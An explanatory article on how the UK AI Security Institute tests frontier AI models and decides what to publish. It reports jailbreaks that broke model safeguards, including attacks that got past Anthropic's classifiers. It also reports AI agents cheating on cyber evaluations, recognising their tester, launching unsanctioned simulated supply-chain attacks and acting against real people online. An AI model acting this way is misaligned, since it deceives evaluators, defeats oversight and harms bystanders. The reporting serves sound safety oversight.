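# How the UK AI Security Institute publishes AI test results while withholding hazardous detail

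## The institute and its rule on what to publish

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. It also looks for weaknesses in the models' safeguards, which are meant to stop them from helping with harmful requests. It publishes some of what it learns, mostly as scores, outlines of its methods and general findings. It withholds test questions, attack methods and sometimes all its results in a particular area.

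The government founded the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, by making an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It took its present name on 14 February 2025, when DSIT (2025) announced what it called a "reset". In July 2026 the government divided DSIT's work among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and the cabinet (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). Shortly before the move, the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100.

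The institute has no power over the companies whose models it tests. Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says that it is not a regulator, will not designate any AI system as "safe" and is not responsible for decisions to release one. Companies give it access voluntarily, often before a model's public release, for what is called pre-deployment testing. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a statutory power of access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say the arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing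 Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Under this system, a company that dislikes what the institute publishes can withhold its next model.

### How the institute tests a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The institute describes its techniques most fully in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024.

The technique that needs the fewest resources is a set of questions. The model answers them, and a second model marks the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. The institute calibrates this automatic marking against experts' scores. In an early test, the AI Safety Institute (2024) put 101 microbiology questions to a range of language models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Question sets test many topics quickly, but they don't resemble the way people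 use a model, and the institute warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

In agent tasks, the evaluator gives the model tools and supporting software and leaves it to work through a problem in many steps. A common format is the capture-the-flag task, a computer security exercise that the model solves by finding a hidden string of text on a target machine. A computer can score the task by checking whether the model produced the string.

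In expert probing, which the institute also calls red teaming, a specialist interacts directly with the model. The specialist may follow a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a loose goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. The specialist usually tries each scenario once, so the method gives detailed results but very little statistical evidence.

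Studies of human users test whether people do better on a task with an AI model than with existing tools such as internet search. The tasks have to be harmless substitutes for the ones that worry evaluators, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to the real tasks.

Finally, evaluators attack a model's safeguards by looking for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to answer requests it should refuse. Working with the company Faculty AI before the Bletchley summit, the institute found that basic prompting broke a model's safeguards immediately and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours.

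In October 2024, the institute was piloting a scheme that tests models in stages. A model first goes through automated tests, which take a few days. If the results are worrying or surprising, one to two weeks of partly manual work follow. The most serious cases then get several weeks of expert probing and perhaps a human study.

The harm from a leak depends on the testing technique. Once a question set is published, it is no longer a reliable measure, because later models may have trained on it. Anyone can use a published jailbreak, at least until the developer fixes the flaw. A transcript of an expert's session with a model may contain the dangerous instructions that the test was checking for.

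### Two promises in the founding paper

DSIT argued for a state evaluator on the grounds that the companies' own tests followed no common standard of quality, and that most took place inside the top companies, where neither governments nor any other outside party could verify the results. It concluded that governments had a role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations".

The founding paper also promises that the institute will "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public, and will pass the outcomes of its evaluations to other countries where it can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Read strictly, the safety condition covers only sharing with other countries, while sharing with the public need only be appropriate. The condition presumably covers the public too, since it is hard to imagine the institute sharing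 more freely with the public than with allied governments.

These commitments conflict when a test finds a dangerous capability. Suppose the institute finds that a model can talk a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. To check that finding, an outsider would need the question, the model's answer and the expert's reasons for marking it correct, and nobody could safely publish any of the three. The conflict stems from DSIT's argument for having an institute. DSIT wrote that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because these require "very sensitive knowledge", which the government can't then show to the public.

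How bad this is depends on what "publicly accountable" means, which DSIT did not define. If it means that members of the public can check the tests, withholding them breaks the promise. It could also mean only that the tester answers to ministers and through them to Parliament, whereas a company answers to its shareholders. Secret tests can meet that standard, provided someone in that chain sees the detail. DSIT's complaint about company testing doesn't settle which meaning applies. A state institute lets the government verify results for itself, but other external parties can verify little more than they could before.

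### The rule of February 2024

On 9 February 2024 the institute published an account of its approach to evaluations. Two sentences in it are the closest thing the institute has to a rule on publication. Under them, the institute keeps details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, subject to restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

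The reason given for secret methods is manipulation of the tests. Danger to the public doesn't come into it.

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute mentioned concerns that someone might in future manipulate AI systems to fail particular evaluation tasks. It did not specify who might manipulate which systems. The familiar worry with AI tests is contamination, in which questions or answers get into a model's training data and the model scores higher than it should. With tests for dangerous abilities, the temptation can be to lower the score, because a low score is the reassuring one. The institute named non-logging guarantees as one protection, which would mean that a developer keeps no record of the prompts the institute sends to its model. It also wanted to work out how much to tell companies "without revealing our full testing methodology", so developers are among the people from whom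 it withholds some of its methods.

This matters because manipulation and danger justify withholding different information. The risk of manipulation is a reason to hide every question in a live test, even the harmless ones, and above all from developers, until the institute retires the test. Concern about danger justifies hiding only hazardous material, for as long as it remains hazardous. It doesn't justify hiding a working jailbreak from the developer, who alone can fix it.

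The institute could still withhold results because they are dangerous, presumably by classing them as "sensitive" or "national security-related". It did not define either term. It also did not say who would choose the select portion, or how, and it did not promise to tell readers when it had left something out. Even a sympathetic reader could read the wording too broadly. Four days after publication, Buckley (2024), in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, a summary for the trade body techUK, gave manipulation as the reason for withholding both detailed results and methods, although the institute had given that reason only for methods.

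The institute published details selectively in the February document, and its choices don't fit its stated reason very well. For a study of bias, it described how a language model gave career advice to an imaginary teenager interested in French and history, and recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% when they were less affluent. For misuse, it gave the overall microbiology scores but none of the questions, and it reported that users had got past a model's safeguards to obtain help with "a dual-use task" but did not identify the task. A developer could tune a model to pass the career test about as easily as to fail a biology quiz, so manipulation is a poor explanation for the difference. In early 2024 the institute was probably already deciding what to publish by how hazardous it was, though its rule didn't say so.

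### What the research agenda leaves out

The AI Security Institute's longest public statement of what it works on is *Our Research Agenda*, dated 6 May 2025 in *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its posts. In the introduction, the institute gives a new version of the rule, writing that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives "due to the sensitivity of our work".

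Fifteen months later, the stated reason for withholding information was sensitivity, a term broad enough to cover hazards, state secrets, commercial confidences and the protection of tests. The secrecy had also spread from the institute's methods, which the 2024 wording covered, to its objectives. Under the 2025 wording, an outsider might not learn that the institute was testing for a particular thing at all.

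The agenda lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Five of them have their own sections, some of which are quite detailed. For cyber misuse, the institute reports more than 80 automated evaluations and names the skills they cover, including vulnerability research and malware development. For autonomous systems, it describes 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The section on criminal misuse includes a sample request for advice on embezzling from a company without the auditors noticing, and the three grades that a marking model can give the reply.

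The institute defines dual-use science in one line, as the risks from AI systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks, which have beneficial uses and can also serve misuse. In a footnote, it states that it will not cover the details of this work, but gives no reason. A fair guess is that the heading includes the chemical and biological work that the institute had named openly in 2024, where a detailed account of a test could come close to instructions for causing harm. The choice of partner supports this guess. In a 2025 letter about the renamed institute, DSIT wrote that it assesses these abilities together with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is part of the Ministry of Defence.

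The footnote applies only to the agenda. The institute published on chemistry and biology before the agenda and has done so since, most recently in two posts about biological AI tools on 26 October 2026.

One item in the agenda does closely match the original 2024 reason. AgentHarm is a collection of harmful tasks for testing whether AI agents refuse them. The institute released it for other researchers to use but kept some as private tasks, which are test items that an evaluator writes and does not publish. It now runs both the public and private tasks on new models before deployment. A model trained to refuse the public tasks could still fail the private ones. The private tasks need not be more dangerous than the public ones.

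### Later policy and freedom of information

The institute does not appear to have replaced or expanded the two sentences of 2024. Its list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, includes pieces on evaluation practice, the security of its test systems and how to report flaws in safeguards, but judging by their titles, none sets out a policy on publication. The October 2024 post comes closest. It mostly describes how the institute handles information internally, by limiting access to named groups on a "need-to-know" basis and using code names for each main company and each pre-deployment exercise. The institute admitted that it was still working out how to disclose findings to a developer when they might relate to national security.

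In principle, people can also request information about the institute under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which obliges public authorities to release it unless an exemption applies. The institute was a directorate within DSIT, according to the department's 2025 tender notice for *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, so requests about it went to the department. In a case recorded in DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024), someone asked how the institute had chosen the guests for an invitation-only conference in San Francisco and what public money would be spent on it. The department released part of the information a week later. Since July 2026 such requests presumably go to the Cabinet Office.

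Test results would be harder to obtain, because section 24 of the Act exempts information where national security requires it. A case from November 2025, unrelated to the institute or AI testing, shows how the exemption can work in practice. DSIT had cited section 24 to refuse a request connected with the 2024 general election. The requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for the Act, and during the investigation the department released the requested report with passages blacked out. The ICO (2025) did not uphold the complaint about those passages. Someone who requested an evaluation might similarly receive a document without its most informative parts.

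So the practice has to be read from the reports themselves.

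## What the reports show and what they leave out

The institute (AISI) withholds detail from its reports in four ways: it leaves models unnamed, keeps test tasks private, refers to attacks by code names and omits whole subjects. The mix varies by report, but none of the main reports from May 2024 to July 2026 gives a British chemistry or biology score for a named model.

### Unnamed models

In its first technical post, from May 2024, AISI (2024) gave results for five large language models already in public use. It called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of naming them, and did not explain why. The results still showed a fair amount about the state of the technology. Most of the models did about as well as people with PhD-level training on chemistry and biology questions. The best solved more than half of a set of cybersecurity exercises meant for high-school students but struggled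 with university-level ones. None completed a software task that would take an expert several hours.

Replacing model names with colours concealed more in the safeguards results. The Green model complied with as many as 28% of one set of harmful questions when testers asked them without attempting a jailbreak. The institute sent each company detailed findings on its own model, so the developer knew its model was Green, but people using the model had no way of knowing.

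Six months later, the institute named the models it had tested when it published jointly with its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025). In November 2024 the two institutes reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1. They also identified the exact release of each rival model used for comparison, so an outsider could test the same software. The o1 results are harder to follow up because the institutes had tested an early version that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release.

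AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, again left out the names of models and companies in its results. The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems, and many of its charts show only the best score that any model had reached by a given date. AISI said it left out the names because it wanted to illustrate trends, not compare developers. This was not a general policy. A month earlier, AISI had published a post on how Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in its alignment tests, and had named all three in the summary.

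Many of the findings in the Trends Report lose little by leaving out names. For example, the finding that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months is about the whole field. The omission matters much more for safeguards. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI attributed such differences mostly to how much effort companies had put into their defences. That is a serious criticism of some companies, but the public can't tell which ones.

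The institute's 2026 cyber reports do name models. In April, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate for Anthropic's model on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The charts name earlier models back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they probably identify many of the systems whose cyber scores had appeared without labels four months earlier.

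A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished the same attack in three of ten attempts, and for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished it in six. AISI also names models when the results reflect badly on the developer. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

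Some results from 2026 are still anonymous. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, completed 11. The paper compares them with an average of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which it does not name.

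AISI's own post from the same month, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, names both American and Chinese models. It covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and finds that the best trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. To show that the gap had narrowed, AISI cited internal tests in which open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months. It did not name those models or publish their scores.

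### Private tasks

The May 2024 post drew on more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology. AISI sorted them into basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of biology, and indicated what each kind required. For example, the basic questions can be answered from textbooks, while the advanced ones require particular research papers or laboratory experience. Some questions were phrased as a novice might ask them, with misconceptions that the model had to notice. The human experts could search the web and take up to an hour per question. These details help a reader interpret the scores, but the institute published none of the questions.

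The joint reports describe the cyber tasks in more detail. For o1, UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 15 from a public student competition and 32 private. Experts rated each task in one or more of nine skill areas, on a scale from no skill to that of a well-resourced state. US AISI and UK AISI gave one-line descriptions of six sample tasks, such as reverse engineering a program deliberately made hard to read. They also printed a sample prompt, which gives the flag's location and the instruction to find it.

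UK AISI reported the results by difficulty level as Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. At the easiest level, which suits someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, o1 solved 79% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. At the next level, for apprentices with one to three years' experience, the report gives conflicting figures for o1, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. The level had 13 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%, so 46% is probably correct. A list of the tasks o1 solved would confirm the figure, but UK AISI did not publish one.

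US AISI did publish such a list for its own cyber tests, which used 40 challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark. Its table names every challenge and gives each model's success rate over ten attempts. It shows, for instance, that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other tested model solved. UK AISI named a few of the tasks on which models' results differed, but readers can't see the task-by-task results behind most of its averages.

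In the Trends Report, AISI said it withheld the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse", a reason missing from its 2024 rule on methods. In one case it did not even say which experiments the tasks involved. It had tested whether models could help a novice with laboratory problems by looking at photographs, and it reported three "anonymised tasks" on which human experts had scored 42%, 48% and 64%. By mid-2025, models were outperforming the experts at this kind of work.

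The institute has since become more open about its cyber tests. AISI described its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", as about 20 machines on four subnetworks, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. A separate paper gives more detail. AISI also said the simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Readers can therefore infer with fair confidence that a model that succeeds can attack a small, badly defended network once someone has given it access.

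AISI published how many of its shorter cyber tasks fell at each skill level. Its comparison of open-weight and closed models used 70 of the suite's 96 tasks: 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. These counts matter because a striking result can depend on only a few tasks. AISI acknowledged that its longer estimates of how much work models can do alone rested on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

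The Kimi K3 assessment uses both the private network and a public test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. When UK AISI and CAISI ran the test, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Other researchers can repeat this part of the assessment without needing anything from either institute.

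### Attacks under code names

When the institute tests safeguards, it usually reports how often an attack works and conceals what the attack is. In the May 2024 post, the label "AISI in-house attack" covered a different attack for each model. AISI described the attacks as relatively basic. Every model it tested with them answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet has more figures. Its main measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. UK AISI used part of a public collection called HarmBench and part of a private set of 115 requests for help with crimes, which it had written in consultation with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Under an attack called "Known Attack #1", the model answered 77.8% of the public requests and 71.8% of the private ones. When the testers tried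 each request five times and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded, the rates were 97.8% and 85.3%.

US AISI and UK AISI also reported that the institute had developed this attack against the previous version of Sonnet, where a single attempt succeeded 98.7% of the time on the public requests and 97.1% on the private ones. The upgrade therefore weakened the attack without stopping it. But "Known Attack #2" worked better on the new version, with a success rate of 35.7% compared with 25.0% on the old one. Another attack, aimed at models working as agents, raised compliance on the AgentHarm tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

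The code names mainly hide which public attack works best on a new model. UK AISI wrote the prompt for the first attack itself but took the strategy from public sources, and it ran "Known Attack #2" and "Known Attack #3" more or less as published. Knowing which works best would save an attacker some time, though a patient one could find out by trying them all. UK AISI did publish the important warning that, in its judgement, the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to malicious questions.

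The o1 report has no safeguards tests. In the Trends Report, AISI dropped the code names and, for its own attacks, mostly reported how long an expert took to find one that worked. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, and found one for every system it tested. One attack took 10 minutes to find and used a publicly known weakness, while another took seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both targeted requests related to biological misuse, one of the subjects companies defend most heavily.

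The hours an expert needs to find an attack are in some ways more informative than a compliance rate. A rate of 78% shows how well an attack works once someone has it, but not how hard it was to find. The hours depend on the expert's skill, however, and AISI expected a novice to take far longer. AISI had named Sonnet while withholding the attack used on it, but the Trends Report gives the hours without disclosing either the model or the attack.

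The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not keep all its attacks secret. In February 2026 it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique it had developed to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Some models attempt harmful tasks without a jailbreak, so there is no attack to withhold. In tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

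### Missing subjects

Both institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability to help with biological research. In the joint report, UK AISI states that it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The o1 report contains the same sentence, and every biology section listed in its contents covers American work.

In both reports, US AISI published Sonnet's scores on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts at planning cloning work, correcting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables and, with software tools, did slightly better at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. US AISI and UK AISI noted that these tests covered general research skills rather than clearly dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. US AISI could therefore publish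 the scores at little risk. UK AISI's own tests were probably closer to dangerous work, since it had said in May 2024 that it was working with government experts to assess the capabilities most relevant to national security.

From those two sentences, readers at least knew that results existed. The joint reports also list what nobody tested. UK AISI listed social engineering, malicious code and knowledge of critical national infrastructure as cyber skills it had not assessed for Sonnet, so readers could tell that those results were missing because the tests had not been run, not because UK AISI had withheld them.

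Of these reports, the Trends Report covers chemistry and biology most fully. AISI had two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first overtook the experts in biology in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts.

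The institute found that from late 2024, models could write laboratory procedures good enough to follow, and it had some of them tested in a laboratory. In a study of people without a scientific background, those who used an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus as those who had only the internet. Models still struggled to design plasmids (rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

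The institute left out the questions, the procedures and the names of the models, so these alarming results do not give anyone a usable procedure. It called the results a subset and said it also tests for other abilities relevant to chemical and biological misuse and assesses models against the companies' own risk thresholds. It did not publish the results of those assessments, which would show whether a particular model had reached a level that its own developer considered dangerous.

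Judging by the titles and summaries in its list of posts, the AI Security Institute has published no report in 2026 on what a named general-purpose model knows about chemistry or biology. The two October posts are about specialised biological tools. One finds that removing hazardous data before training makes open-weight protein models safer, but that further training by someone else may undo the effect.

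The other post is about whether AI agents that write code can rebuild a biological tool from limited information about it. In *ReproBAIT*, apparently the paper behind the post, Muthupandiyan (2026) gave agents training data, a fixed budget and varying amounts of information, then scored the tools they built. There was moderate evidence that some agents had memorised the original tools. Muthupandiyan concluded that developers may need to be more careful about what they publish, because descriptions of a tool could help others recreate parts of it and so weaken controls on access. This concern also applies to the institute's own reports.

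The omission has also become harder to notice. The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview covers only cyber skills and does not mention biology, so a reader can't tell whether the institute tested the model for it. By contrast, the July post on open-weight models warns that its results support no conclusions about other abilities. In the table below, "all except cyber" means that a report gives only cyber results, whether or not the institute tested other subjects.

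| Report | Models named? | Tasks | Areas omitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, May 2024 update | No, five colours | Public and private | None stated |
| US AISI and UK AISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Yes | Public and private | UK biology results |
| US AISI and UK AISI, o1, December 2024 | Yes | Public and private | UK biology results; safeguards |
| AISI, Trends Report, December 2025 | No | Mostly private | Some chemistry and biology results |
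| AISI, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Private | All except cyber |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Yes | Private | All except cyber |
| AISI, open-weight models, July 2026 | Yes, except those in the 2025 tests | Private | All except cyber |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, July 2026 | Chinese models only, in the text | Public and private | All except cyber |

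## Why detail is withheld and who receives it

The institute's statements and reports point to three reasons for withholding detail: it could help someone do harm, publishing a test would spoil it, and some of the information is confidential to companies or security agencies. More than one reason can apply to the same item, such as a hazardous biology question that is part of a test still in use. But the reasons justify withholding detail from different people and for different lengths of time.

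### Danger

A working jailbreak, or a model's correct answer to a question about growing a pathogen, is dangerous enough to justify withholding it. The questions themselves are less dangerous because they contain no instructions, although a good set of them would show which steps experts consider hard.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid producing the hazardous material at all. In May 2024, AISI wanted to know whether jailbroken models answered harmful questions competently or merely complied. It asked the models harmless questions on similar subjects before and after applying the jailbreak, rather than marking the harmful answers for correctness, and found no substantial drop in quality. This let AISI report that a jailbroken model might give correct dangerous answers without showing readers one.

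A jailbreak remains dangerous until developers have fixed every model it works on, but knowledge of how to make a weapon may remain dangerous for decades. There is little safety reason to withhold scores, because nobody can learn a procedure from a percentage, though a would-be attacker might use the scores to choose a model.

An omission protects the public less when someone can easily fill the gap. The institute's October 2026 study of biological AI tools, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives some evidence of how easily this can be done. In the study, Muthupandiyan asked four AI agents to rebuild parts of three tools: ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein sequence to fit a given shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures; and a closed-source program for designing molecules. Each agent had up to 12 hours on one graphics processor, with training data but no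 internet access. The agents received the full paper describing the tool in half of the 72 attempts and only the abstract in the other half.

The score was the rebuilt tool's performance on one measure, as a percentage of the original's. The table gives the average of three attempts, with the abstract-only score first and the full-paper score second.

| Agent | Molecular design tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
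| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6 / 100.7 | 101.0 / 109.5 | 19.6 / 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8 / 99.5 | 82.1 / 90.5 | 101.1 / 99.6 (lookup table) |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7 / 99.2 | 87.1 / 92.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5 / 99.9 | 67.9 / 76.7 | 2.1 / 18.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on RFdiffusion3 by returning known protein structures from a lookup table instead of training a model, so its scores aren't real successes. No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. The other two tools were cheap to imitate, at an average of about $13 per attempt for the molecular tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

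Withholding the full paper made little difference. It lowered the four agents' average score on ProteinMPNN from 92.2% to 84.5% and did not lower the score on the molecular tool. The institute's reports resemble an abstract because they outline the work but omit the working details, so this result suggests that such omissions may offer less protection than intended.

However, the study probably understates what omission can achieve. In 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, an automated check found signs that the agent remembered details of the tool, whose code is public. Only three of the 24 attempts at the molecular tool showed such signs, but those agents just had to produce chemically valid molecules, useful or not. The agents also had the training data and could measure their own progress. Someone trying to reconstruct a virus-recovery procedure that AISI left out of its Trends Report would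 need a laboratory to test it.

The failures on RFdiffusion3 don't show that secrecy works either, because the tool's original training code also scored zero when Muthupandiyan ran it for 12 hours on the same kind of processor.

Muthupandiyan concluded that withholding code does not by itself ensure control over a tool's capabilities, and suggested considering controls on data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends that developers of powerful dual-use biological models verify who their users are. It also recommends that companies building AI agents privately test how those agents could interact with biological models. Someone can therefore doubt that withholding code protects a tool and still want the tests kept private.

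### Validity of the tests

Even harmless questions, such as the ones AISI used to check the quality of jailbroken answers, need protection while a test is live.

In two of its 2024 reports, AISI compared models' scores on public and private cyber tasks to check whether having test material in the training data was inflating the results. For one of them, a May 2024 post, it used 95 public capture-the-flag tasks from student competitions and had experts write 10 private ones, which it could be certain were not in any training data. The models did about as well on the private tasks, so AISI thought it unlikely that leaked solutions explained the results.

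Six months later, US AISI and UK AISI reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored slightly lower on private tasks than on public ones. UK AISI said this could be consistent with contamination, but called the comparison "highly uncertain" because there were few tasks, the public and private sets covered different mixes of skills, and the difficulty ratings were not blind. UK AISI still took the results as some evidence that contamination did not explain its broad conclusions.

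Neither comparison found much contamination, but I don't think this shows that the institute could publish its tasks without much loss. Developers had little reason to tune their models to student puzzles but would have a strong reason to tune them to questions they knew the government was using. The rebuilding study also shows that models can retain published material. In Claude Opus 5's abstract-only attempts at ProteinMPNN, an average of 6.3% of the code exactly matched long stretches of the original.

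Keeping tasks private does not guarantee a valid test. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In April, it had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. A model that knows who is testing it might behave differently even on questions it has never seen.

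The institute could publish a test's harmless questions after retiring it, but it may be slow to retire tests because it needs the same tasks to compare new models with older ones. Its publication rule does not commit it to releasing retired tests.

### Confidentiality

The institute receives some of its information in confidence. Before releasing a model, a company may show the institute the unannounced product and the design of its defences. Security agencies hold information about particular ways of causing harm and the people who might use them. The institute said in 2024 that detailed risk modelling often requires such information.

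A company has a weaker case for secrecy once its model is on sale and the flaws are fixed, though it may want to keep the design of its defences private for longer. Information from an agency can stay secret for as long as releasing it would expose a source or help an adversary. Outsiders cannot judge when that period is over.

Confidentiality can also cover details that nobody claims are dangerous. In the rebuilding study, Muthupandiyan withheld the name of the molecular design tool because of commercial sensitivity, and the date of the tool's paper so that readers could not work out the name, so outside researchers cannot repeat that third of the study.

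One objection is that this secrecy protects companies as well as the public. The Trends Report did not name the company whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes, which spared that company embarrassment.

Defenders of this practice reply that developers grant access voluntarily and might grant none without confidentiality, which would leave the government knowing no more than the public does. Access proved fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described reports later that month that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. In October, the AI minister said the institute would keep its pre-release access after what Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI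 and Anthropic models before release*, called a White House hold.

The reply is right that access depends on goodwill, but a White House hold is a different problem from a company's anger at a bad report, and more discretion by the institute might not have prevented the hold. Some evidence also suggests that companies tolerate publicity. AISI published results that named Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a month later it had results for a newer version. The need for access justifies keeping a company's secrets, but it is a weaker reason to leave the company's name off a bad result.

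### What developers receive

Developers receive the detail that is most useful for fixing flaws. US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their initial findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and later worked with the company much more closely. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two institutes repeatedly attacked the company's "constitutional classifiers", a defence system that detects and blocks jailbreaks.

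The testers found that hidden instructions and false annotations could get past early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic patched those weaknesses. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges. Anthropic decided that blocking this one attack would not be enough, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. The testers also found that an automated system could turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that finding to make improvements when it published its account.

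Anthropic, in turn, gave the testers unprotected versions of its models, details of how its safeguards worked, a record of known vulnerabilities and direct access to the classifiers' scores. At times the teams were in contact daily. The testers could therefore find flaws that might take an ordinary attacker much longer, but they also held a lot of information that would be dangerous if it leaked.

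OpenAI published its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day. NIST (2025), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said both companies had described concrete security improvements. AISI wrote in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that the work is meant to inform governments about risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

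All these organisations have an interest in showing that the collaboration works, and Anthropic gave no figures for how much harder its repaired system was to break. But a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, so I find the account of what went wrong fairly convincing.

The institute does not share every detail with developers. A company needs to see an attack to repair a safeguard, but it can learn that its model is good at biology without seeing the test questions. Without the questions, it has to trust the institute's score or try to reproduce it with its own tests, a problem the institute had not resolved in October 2024.

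### What governments receive and how the institute guards it

According to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the institute's specialist team shares its chemical and biological findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments to inform decisions on deployment, research and policy. The biology results missing from the public reports have therefore probably reached some people who could act on them, though the paper does not list Parliament among the recipients.

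Inside the institute, the named access lists and code names are meant to stop people outside the testing team from learning which model is being tested. Government security experts helped design the institute's systems, and the institute regularly runs or pays for trial break-ins.

Lists and code names restrict what people can learn, but the agents under test can also be a security problem. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It was then able to resume most testing.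 These changes should help protect secrets as well as bystanders, since an agent with internet access could also send test material out.

### The comparison with computer security

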